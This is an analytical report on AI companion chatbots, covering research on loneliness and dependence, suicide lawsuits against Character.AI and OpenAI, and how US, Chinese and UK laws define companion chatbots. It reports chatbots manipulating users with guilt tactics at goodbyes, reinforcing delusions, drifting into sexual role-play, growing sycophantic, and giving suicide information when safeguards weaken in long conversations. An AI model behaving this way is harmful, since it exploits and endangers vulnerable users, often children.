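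−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Through this path, a one standard deviation increase in intensity was associated with a small fall in well-being, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so the order of events is uncertain. Someone whose closest friends had moved away, for example, might start using Character.AI more and feel worse because of the move. More than 60% of the original participants did not return for the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

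Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, so they could better examine whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. When people increased their use of chatbots for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. But on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory, which is another reason to be cautious about the single-question result.

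Exclusive use may be riskier for people with few other relationships. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. This fits that claim, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that isolated people in distress look for support wherever they can find it.

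### What teenagers describe

Young users have described experiences that these small numbers can obscure. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on posts from 260 Reddit communities and analyses 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that were probably written by teenagers. The posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also emotional dependence, disrupted schoolwork and chatbots that drifted into unwanted sexual role-play. Some users felt guilt or grief over a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial.

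Memory seems more important here than in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that a chatbot comes to feel like a partner when it responds to what the user has just said, maintains continuity with past conversations and seems to have its own point of view. Users can then experience forgotten details, a changed model or an outage as a disruption to the relationship.

The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, so they were bound to find troubled users. They also used a language model to estimate users' ages from clues such as references to school. In a check of 1,000 posts against reference labels, about 95% of the posts the model labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

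### Benefits for lonely users

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. That is compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month and did not extend to their general health. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening without making its user less lonely over the year.

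Attachment also differs from addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

Studies also disagree on whether lonely people are at greater risk. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher well-being, especially if they were very lonely. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had little human contact. Among those users, however, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier.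 The Guangzhou study looked at volunteers at a single point in time, so it cannot show cause. Still, it suggests that a law aimed at dependence would fit the harm better than one aimed at companionship.

Companies design products to prolong use, so users' loneliness cannot explain all heavy use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In tests on the general population, these tactics significantly increased engagement. A regulator can object to these tactics without first proving that the extra engagement made anyone ill.

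### The deaths and the lawsuits

Individual deaths influenced legislators more than any of these studies did. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the product's dangerous design had made him dependent on it and contributed to his death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether her allegations were true.

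Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after talking at length with ChatGPT. In a lawsuit, his parents allege that he began using it for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

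Fraser and colleagues list other cases, including a Belgian father who died after exchanges with a chatbot on Chai, and Jaswant Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a Replika chatbot. They treat the cases as warnings of how serious harm could plausibly happen, but say the cases do not establish general causality. The cases tend to involve emotionally intense conversations in which the chatbot reinforced harmful or delusional beliefs and nothing brought in another person. Such outcomes are rare relative to the number of users, but they are probably under-reported because coroners and doctors seldom record whether someone had been using AI.

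A death after heavy chatbot use is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 72,000 users of a service with 800 million users, about the size Fraser and colleagues give for ChatGPT, would die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect on anyone. Evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death therefore has to come from what it wrote and how the user responded.

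Trials cannot settle the question either. Following 2,000 people for four weeks gives about 154 person-years of observation. If chatbots caused one additional death per 100,000 users a year, the expected number of additional deaths in such a trial would be 0.0015. The trial could show no effect, although the same rate would mean 8,000 additional deaths a year among 800 million users.

The evidence is better that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that broke its own rules. Legislators therefore have a reason to worry about long conversations whether or not the user is attached to the chatbot.

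Eight state attorneys general made broader claims when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. Several of the states' allegations do not depend on the user having a relationship with ChatGPT.

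Most legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts or for better studies. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced across the US in 2026, of which 16 became law.

### Model strength and harm from a single exchange

The trials described here show that people can become attached to a model that is not especially powerful. Kirk and colleagues made people more or less attached to Llama 3.1 70B by changing only its manner. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU threshold. None of the trials compared a weak model with a strong one while keeping its manner the same, so they do not directly measure the effect of model strength.

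Greater capability could still increase harm, by making a model more persuasive, or reduce it, by helping the model detect sooner that a user is in danger. Newer models have also tended to be warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest this is because companies train models on people's ratings of brief conversations, when warmth appeals most. Both trials used models now well behind the best available, so their results may understate or overstate the effects of a 2026 model.

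Some harms don't depend on a relationship. In its first reply to a stranger, a chatbot can give the wrong dose of a medicine or give dangerous information to someone who is suicidal. Namvarpour and colleagues note that earlier safety studies mostly tested chatbots with separate prompts about subjects such as self-harm, sexual assault and drugs. A more capable model might well do better on the medicine question, and neither the length nor the warmth of the conversation matters much there. Legislators who want chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users therefore have good reason to apply that duty to any chatbot the public can use, starting with the first message. A duty to limit emotional dependence can reasonably start later, once a user keeps coming back.

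## How do laws define a relationship?

Few companion chatbot laws define a relationship. Most list signs of one and cover any chatbot that shows them. California's law covers chatbots based on what they can do for their users. New York's coverage depends mainly on what a chatbot does, and coverage under the federal GUARD Act, as senators first wrote it, depends on what the chatbot's makers designed it to do.

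The Future of Privacy Forum considers these the three most influential models for defining companion chatbots. Its *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorted the bills pending in February 2026 and found eleven ways to define a regulated chatbot. Five applied to chatbots in general, three to companion chatbots and three to mental health chatbots.

### New York's behaviour test

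Section 1700 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, applies to AI systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things:

- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, in order to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct reply
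- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins its three criteria with "and", so a system must meet all of them. A chatbot that remembers everything and discusses a user's divorce every night is outside the definition if it never raises an emotional question itself.

The opening phrase, "designed to simulate", adds intent to what is otherwise a test of behaviour. A company could argue that its product has all three behaviours because they are helpful, and that nobody designed it to simulate a relationship. The word "by" weakens that argument, since it presents the behaviours as the way a system simulates a relationship. A court could therefore infer the design from the behaviour.

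The law counts platonic interactions and companionship as human relationships, so romance is not necessary. It does not define an "emotion-based" question or specify how often a chatbot must ask one. A single question such as "Are you nervous about tomorrow?" might be enough, or a court might look for a habit of asking such questions.

Small edits to this list can greatly change which systems it covers. Gluck and Fryc found that bills in Virginia and Tennessee copied New York's structure but did not require the unprompted questions to be emotional. Under that wording, an unprompted "Did you finish your essay?" would count, so a study app could meet the test much more easily.

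New York's list requires memory and does not mention warmth, so it also fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues rather poorly. Even a very affectionate chatbot would be exempt if it forgot its user after every session.

### California's relational capacity test

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its natural-language interface and adaptive, human-like responses, which almost any modern chatbot has. It then narrows this to systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025).

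A chatbot can meet this test on the day it launches, before anyone has formed a relationship with it, so the state can require safeguards from the first conversation. But capacity is a loose idea, because many chatbots that weren't built for companionship could provide it if a lonely person asked.

The law does not define "social needs" or "relationship", and it is unclear whether "including by" introduces two requirements or two examples. If they are requirements, a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh is exempt because it cannot sustain a relationship. If they are examples, the law might still cover that chatbot for meeting social needs in some other way.

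The Future of Privacy Forum lists the features as though a chatbot needs all of them. However, one of the law's exclusions gives some support to the looser reading, that a chatbot need not have every feature. The law exempts voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. If a companion chatbot had to be able to sustain a relationship, most of those speakers would already be outside the law and would hardly need an exemption.

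The forum describes California's definition as slightly broader than New York's because it does not mention a retained history or unsolicited prompts. The difference could be large in practice, since a chatbot that remembers its user and speaks warmly but only answers the user's prompts fails New York's test and probably meets California's.

California kept this definition when it passed a second companion law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", in September 2026. Memory still does not affect which chatbots the law covers, but it is one of the features the law restricts for children once a chatbot is covered. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines "persistent conversational memory" as a companion chatbot's use of prior conversations in future ones, excluding information needed to keep a child safe, identify a user or apply a user's preferences.

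### The GUARD Act's move away from intent

The Future of Privacy Forum describes an intent test as one based on whether a system was "designed or marketed" to simulate companionship. It uses the GUARD Act, a bill that would keep minors away from AI companions, as the model. The bill's definition has changed since the forum classified it, and the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) shows both the deleted wording and its replacement.

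The 2025 version covered chatbots that gave adaptive, human-like responses and were "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic conversation, or any other simulated interpersonal or emotional interaction. Neither version's definition contains the word "marketed", so advertising would have mattered only as evidence of what the company designed the chatbot to do.

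The original bill's intent test was broad because "interpersonal interaction" can describe almost any conversation. The digital-rights group EFF wrote that the bill could have applied to nearly every AI chatbot or search tool.

The substitute that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026 no longer refers to design. It covers a chatbot that behaves in a way that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction, provided that the chatbot also does at least one of the following:

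- persistently responds in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to them
- engages in interactions that involve emotional disclosures from the user
- presents a persistent identity, persona or character and also holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

This is much closer to a behaviour test than to an intent test, but it differs from New York's because any one item on the list is enough. A chatbot that expresses love for its user could be covered even if it has no memory and asks no questions. The affection item is also closer than anything in New York's list to the warmth that Kirk and colleagues varied in their trial.

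The item about emotional disclosures is the hardest to limit, because it depends partly on what the user chooses to reveal. EFF warns that it might cover a customer service bot that recognises frustration and responds with sympathy. Most such bots should fall outside it, because one apology for a lost parcel hardly simulates a sustained relationship. But the bill also refers to "emotional interaction", and it is unclear whether "sustained" applies to that phrase too.

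Bills in Oklahoma, Missouri, Hawaii, Virginia and Florida also included intent tests, according to Gluck and Fryc. None of these bills was among the enacted laws that their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed in late August.

### Ongoing emotional interaction in China

China has a single national rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rule covers services offered to the public that both imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication and provide ongoing emotional interaction.

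The draft that regulators published in December 2025 covered AI services that interact emotionally with users, whether or not the interaction is ongoing. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, pointed out that this could include nearly every public chatbot, since most will respond emotionally if prompted. The draft also imposed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", which it did not define. These separate duties suggested that the rest of the draft applied to more than companions. Singer and Sheehan nevertheless doubted that regulators would impose such demanding rules on every chatbot, because doing so would damage China's AI companies.

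The final text is narrower in two ways. It adds a requirement that emotional interaction be ongoing, so one sympathetic exchange should not be enough. It also expressly excludes services such as customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as they do not involve ongoing emotional interaction. Because of that condition, the exclusions mostly illustrate the main test rather than create separate exemptions. For example, an education service could lose its exclusion if a pupil began confiding in it every night.

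Regulators still have to decide when an interaction counts as emotional. While the rule was in draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on China's cybersecurity standards committee, proposed three criteria, of which a system would have to meet two:

- its emotion recognition is switched on
- the results of that recognition affect its replies
- it has a "structured empathetic style".

The proposed definition may be broader than it looks. A company that turns on emotion recognition usually wants to use the results, so systems will often meet the first two criteria together. An AI maths tutor that detected frustration and offered an easier problem would meet both, even if it showed no empathy. The proposal also doesn't specify how many such exchanges make an interaction ongoing.

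In the meantime, companies have had to interpret the rule themselves. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that Tencent closed the user-built personas in its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, announced they would do the same around 15 July. All three kept their general assistants. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to its companion app Maoxiang, where the mode for minors offers only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. The companies seem to have treated user-built personas as the clearest sign of a relationship, although the definition does not depend on personas alone.

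China's rules apply to AI services based on the relationships they form with users, but they also include a size trigger. A provider must assess a service's safety before launch, however small the service is, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

### Definitions that cover almost any conversation

Some companion laws barely refer to a relationship. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. A chatbot can do that in its first reply, without memory, a persona or any emotional content. These laws limit their scope mostly through exceptions for business uses and narrow functions.

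This wording avoids difficult arguments about what a relationship is, and it suits duties that should apply from the first message. But it does little to identify which products encourage dependence, because it covers a museum guide and a virtual boyfriend alike.

New York took a similar approach in a second law, which protects minors. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". It calls such a system a "covered AI companion" even if the system does not behave like a companion. An earlier version used the term "advanced chatbot" with almost the same definition. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to that definition because it covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface.

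This law bars chatbots from using the relational features with minors. A chatbot may not ask them unprompted emotional questions, imply that it has a personal relationship with them, or use personal matters that they revealed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Section 1700 remains in force, so memory and emotional questions now help trigger one New York law and are restricted by the other. Restricting the features has the advantage of protecting children even if a chatbot shows only one of them.

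### A romance app and a tutoring bot

Two hypothetical products show how much the wording of a legal definition matters. One is a romance app with a virtual girlfriend who remembers past conversations, tells the user she loves him, asks how he is feeling and talks with him about his life. The other is a tutoring bot that helps a 14-year-old with her schoolwork. It remembers which algebra topics she found hard and encourages her when she improves. It will answer an unrelated question about football, but it has no persona and never asks about her feelings.

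| Definition | Romance app | Tutoring bot |
|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1700 | Covered: it does all three listed things | Not covered: it asks no unprompted emotional questions |
| California SB 243 | Covered: it can meet a need for companionship | Unclear: friendly tutoring may or may not meet "social needs" |
| GUARD Act, 2025 text | Covered: its makers designed it to simulate companionship | Unclear: encouragement may count as simulated "interpersonal" interaction |
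| GUARD Act, 2026 substitute | Covered: it expresses affection for the user | Probably not covered: it shows no affection, hears no emotional disclosures and has no persona |
| China, December 2025 draft | Covered: it engages in emotional interaction | Possibly covered: encouragement could count as emotional interaction |
| China, final Measures | Covered: the emotional interaction is ongoing | Not covered: education is excluded without ongoing emotional interaction |
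| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Covered: it simulates conversation | Covered because it simulates conversation, unless an exception for narrow functions applies |
| New York's law for minors | Covered: it gives ongoing, adaptive responses | Covered: it gives ongoing, adaptive responses |

These results are interpretations of the wording, and a court or regulator could disagree. Every definition covers the romance app, so legislators who only wanted to reach products like it could have used almost any of them. The definitions differ on products that have some features of a relationship but a different purpose.

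Small changes to the tutoring bot would change several results. If it began each session by asking how the pupil felt about her next exam, it would be asking unprompted emotional questions. Since it already has a memory, it would then meet two of New York's three conditions. It might still fail the third, which concerns personal matters, because algebra does not clearly count as one.

Now suppose she told the bot that her classmates were bullying her, and it listened and asked about them the following week. The bot might then meet all three conditions, and the company would have to argue that it had not designed the bot to simulate a relationship. Her disclosure could also bring the bot under the GUARD Act substitute. If these talks became regular, China's exclusion for education might no longer apply.

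Any of this could happen without the company changing its software. A general-purpose model can respond to a pupil's troubles as readily as to her equations, so the same tutor could meet a definition with one pupil but not with another. California avoids some of this instability by looking at what the bot can do, but it then has to decide whether a capability that most pupils never use is enough to meet the definition.

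### The laws in twelve states

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. They report that most of the twelve laws cover only bots that have anthropomorphic features and sustain relationships across multiple interactions. That wording is close to California's, which suggests that California's law has influenced other states more than New York's has.

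California and New York, two of the largest of the twelve states already on the list, added laws that change what chatbot companies must do there. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September as part of a set of online child-safety bills (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Many of its requirements begin in July 2027. New York's law for minors followed in October and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

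Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of chatbot law. In late August, Gluck and Fryc listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states. The three extra states were Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, and Utah's law concerns mental health chatbots.

More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. In February, Gluck and Fryc classified one of them, Michigan's SB 760, as following New York's behaviour test. The bill has passed one chamber.

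### Federal bills

Senator Josh Hawley and a group of senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. After the Judiciary Committee reported the substitute on 11 May 2026, the bill went onto the Senate's calendar, making it available for a vote by the full chamber. K-12 Dive reports that House members introduced a matching bill on the day the committee considered the Senate bill.

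The GUARD Act would leave state laws in place. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes this because companies would still face different rules in different states. ITIF also opposes the act's ban on AI companions for minors and would prefer better parental controls and more transparency about what companions discuss with children.

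The House passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the bill would require AI chatbots to disclose that they are not human. This duty does not depend on a relationship, and it is a small part of a wider package on children's online safety. Supporters describe the bill as a federal minimum that states could exceed, but a coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that it might limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

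Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". By late August, Gluck and Fryc listed two Senate chatbot bills that had passed committee, Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act.

In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, partly in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill on companion chatbots that would prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

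No federal chatbot bill had passed both chambers of Congress by late August. The House left a provision overriding state AI laws out of the KIDS Act, but PYMNTS reported that Senate negotiators were expected to reconsider such a provision.

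## Do relational definitions reach general assistants such as ChatGPT?

California's companion law probably covers ChatGPT, and New York's new law for minors almost certainly does, but New York's 2025 law might not. Much of the difference comes from the laws' explicit exclusions for products such as customer service bots. People use a general assistant to write code and plan holidays, but also to talk about their troubles. Its status therefore depends on whether an exclusion is based on a product's main purpose or on everything people use it for.

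### New York's exclusion for work tools

ChatGPT would fall under section 1700, the 2025 law, only if it met the three-part behaviour test. ChatGPT remembers past sessions and will discuss a user's divorce for weeks, so any dispute would probably be about whether it asks unprompted emotional questions and whether OpenAI designed it to simulate a relationship.

Even if ChatGPT met the test, OpenAI could try to rely on an exclusion. The text in Counsel Stack's *§ 1700. Definitions* excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service, or solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. It also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, or research or technical assistance. Only this last exclusion could plausibly apply to the public version of ChatGPT.

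The word "primarily" helps OpenAI, because a product can have a main purpose and still do other things. OpenAI also has some evidence about ChatGPT's main purpose. O'Leary (2026) reports in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that in any given week almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users go to it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. But many of the same teenagers may also confide in it that week, and the figure doesn't show how OpenAI designed or advertised the product.

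The word "and" makes the exclusion harder for OpenAI to claim, because it has to show that ChatGPT was both designed and marketed primarily for work. Fraser and colleagues point to an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT might "act like a friend" and write erotica for verified adults. They consider it unclear whether the New York law covers ChatGPT, but argue that it should be read to do so. The exclusion fits a coding assistant much better, even one that remembers its user, because its makers both design and sell it for technical work.

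### California's "used only" test

California's carve-out is much harder for a general assistant to meet. It exempts bots "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance, so any other use disqualifies a bot. People also use ChatGPT for recipes, bedtime stories and help with family arguments. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the California law appears to apply to ChatGPT.

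A product that doesn't qualify for a carve-out is covered by the law only if it also meets the main definition, which requires that it be capable of meeting a user's social needs. An email-drafting tool might lose the exclusion because a few users chat with it about their weekends, but the law still wouldn't cover it if it couldn't sustain anything like a relationship. ChatGPT probably does meet the main definition, since it gives human-like responses, remembers its users and will talk about whatever is troubling them.

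Lawyers disagree about how far this definition extends. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) advises companies that the law probably covers any language model that can hold a conversation over several turns and that users can prompt to show human-like qualities. That reading may be too broad, because the statute refers to a relationship "across multiple interactions" and several turns can occur in a single conversation. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* reads both states' laws more narrowly, as targeting systems that simulate human-like companionship and not ordinary task-based chatbots. This reading fits New York's wording better than California's, which defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the uncertainty to continue, particularly for general-purpose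 conversational products.

The law's duties fall on the operator of a "companion chatbot platform", which it defines as a platform that lets a user engage with "companion chatbots". In *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the plural to mean that the law applies only to platforms offering more than one chatbot. If they are right, a company that offers everyone the same virtual girlfriend would be exempt, which would be strange for a companion law. Courts often read a plural in a statute to include the singular, so they might well reject this reading. ChatGPT would probably be covered either way, because OpenAI also offers many customised versions of it, called GPTs, in an online store.

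### What California legislators were told about ChatGPT

A company could quote the legislature's own papers to argue that the California law does not cover its assistant. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), written for a July hearing, contrasts companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI with "general-use models such as ChatGPT". The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), which staff prepared for the Assembly's September vote, repeats the sentence.

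The rest of the July analysis makes this a weak argument. The sentence describes how companies market their products, and the bill's definition doesn't mention marketing. When a coalition led by the trade group TechNet complained that the bill still included general-purpose models, committee staff agreed that it did and called including them "essential". The staff cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT after prompting it to act like a neglectful boyfriend.

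TechNet's coalition also asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews meets a user's "social needs". Staff answered using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which defines social needs as needs for belonging, usually met by friends, partners and family. A mock interview would not normally count, but the bill would cover a chatbot if people designed it or used it in a way that began to meet those needs. On this reading, the bill would probably not cover a tutoring bot that sticks to algebra.

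The later amendments also suggest that the legislature knowingly left general assistants within the law's scope. The July version excluded only customer service bots. The enacted law also excluded productivity tools, some video game characters and some voice-activated speakers, but legislators kept the word "only" and did not exclude general assistants. TechNet was still objecting to the inclusion of general assistants in September.

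Staff were more explicit in April 2026, when they wrote in their analysis of AB 1988 that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". They noted that many general-purpose systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. A court might give this analysis less weight than the 2025 papers, because staff wrote it after SB 243 had passed. According to the same analysis, the California Broadband & Video Association wanted the state to adopt New York's definition instead, which suggests that at least some in the industry consider New York's narrower.

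### New York's law for minors

New York's second law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, much more clearly covers general assistants. Its definition of a "covered AI companion" requires only "ongoing, adaptive responses", which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all give.

Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a covered AI companion also "includes but is not limited to" an AI companion as section 1700 defines it. But the cross-reference covers only the paragraphs that contain the behaviour test and the description of human relationships, and omits the next paragraph, which contains the carve-outs. OpenAI could therefore persuade a court that ChatGPT is primarily a work tool under the 2025 law and still have duties for it under the new one.

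S9051B has its own exemptions, and they are narrow:

- a chatbot offered solely for customer service or for information about a business's products, if it cannot respond on other topics
- a chatbot offered solely for efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance, if it cannot respond on other topics
- a system that a business uses for internal purposes or employee productivity.

A general assistant fails the second exemption on two counts, because companies offer it for many purposes and it will answer questions about almost anything. Many specialised tools could also fail. The hypothetical tutoring bot would not qualify if it answered an off-topic question about football, even if a court accepted that algebra lessons were technical assistance. Nor would a coding assistant that gave break-up advice.

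The statute doesn't define "unable to respond," so it is also unclear what the phrase requires. Companies usually keep a language model on topic by instructing it to refuse other requests, but users often get around such instructions. A court might accept reliable refusals as inability, or it might find that one workaround proves the bot was able to respond.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, already had this definition under the name "advanced chatbot". Legislators later changed the name without narrowing the category. They added the exemption for efficiency, research and technical tools, but applied the off-topic condition to both that exemption and the one for customer service. The January version also exempted the internal systems of state and local agencies. The final version mentions only business entities, so a public school might no longer qualify.

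Politicians have described the law in ways that suggest different answers. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports Hochul's statement that no company should be peddling chatbots that pretend to be a child's "friend or more", which sounds like a description of companion apps. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, justified it by citing the death of Adam Raine, who had been using ChatGPT. A law that excluded ChatGPT would not have addressed that case.

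### China's exclusions and Britain's plan

China excludes work, education and question-answering tools only as long as they do not engage in ongoing emotional interaction. Unlike the American exclusions, China's do not depend on what a company advertises or whether its assistant can go off topic. An assistant could answer an occasional question about heartbreak and still be excluded.

Whether a general assistant is covered therefore depends on how it treats its users over time. The Chinese companies that dropped user-built personas but kept their assistants seem to have decided that the assistants could stay outside the rule, though regulators may read it differently.

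Britain may regulate individual features instead. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes a plan that the UK government announced in June alongside its ban on social media for under-16s. For under-18s, the government would ban "romantic companion" chatbots and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on AI chatbots more widely. The restriction could apply to ChatGPT without anyone having to decide whether it is a companion.

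When McStay wrote in July, nobody had defined an intimate functionality. A definition limited to sexual role-play would be fairly easy to write, but it would miss most of what concerns McStay. A survey by McStay and Vian Bakir found that teenagers mainly used ChatGPT and seldom for romance. A definition based on companionship or emotional support would cover more of that use, but it would be hard to draft, and a well-funded company could easily argue that its product fell just outside it.

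McStay proposes borrowing from a standard that McStay's own working group wrote and the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026. It distinguishes weak empathy, which is detecting and responding to someone's emotional state, from strong empathy, which also involves feeling and a sense of responsibility. Technology has "emulated empathy" when it has only the weak kind but appears to have the strong kind. McStay thinks this gap is what makes a functionality intimate, and finds it in every general assistant tuned to sound warm.

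This account is useful for explaining what may mislead users, but a law based on it would apply very broadly. If no current system has strong empathy, any chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry, that must be hard" may falsely appear to have it. Regulators would still have to decide how much simulated sympathy is too much, and for that they would need something like China's condition that the interaction be ongoing.

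### Whether a definition that covers every chatbot is relational

One way to check whether a trigger is relational is to see whether the law still applies without the relationship. For a friendly general assistant with memory, the test is whether the law would still cover it if its maker removed the memory, made it impersonal and had it decline emotional conversations.

| Rule | What excludes a work tool | The friendly assistant | The impersonal assistant |
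|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1700 | Its makers primarily designed and marketed it for efficiency, research or technical help | Unclear | Not covered |
| California SB 243 | People use it only for listed business or technical purposes | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| China, final Measures | It has no ongoing emotional interaction with users | Covered if emotional interaction is ongoing | Not covered |
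| New York's law for minors | Its operator offers it solely for a listed purpose and, except for internal business systems, it cannot answer off topic | Covered | Covered |

By this measure, California's trigger is relational even though it probably covers ChatGPT. It would cover a friendly assistant but not an impersonal one. It may exclude few of today's leading assistants, because most of them have memory and a pleasant manner, but that could change if the products do.

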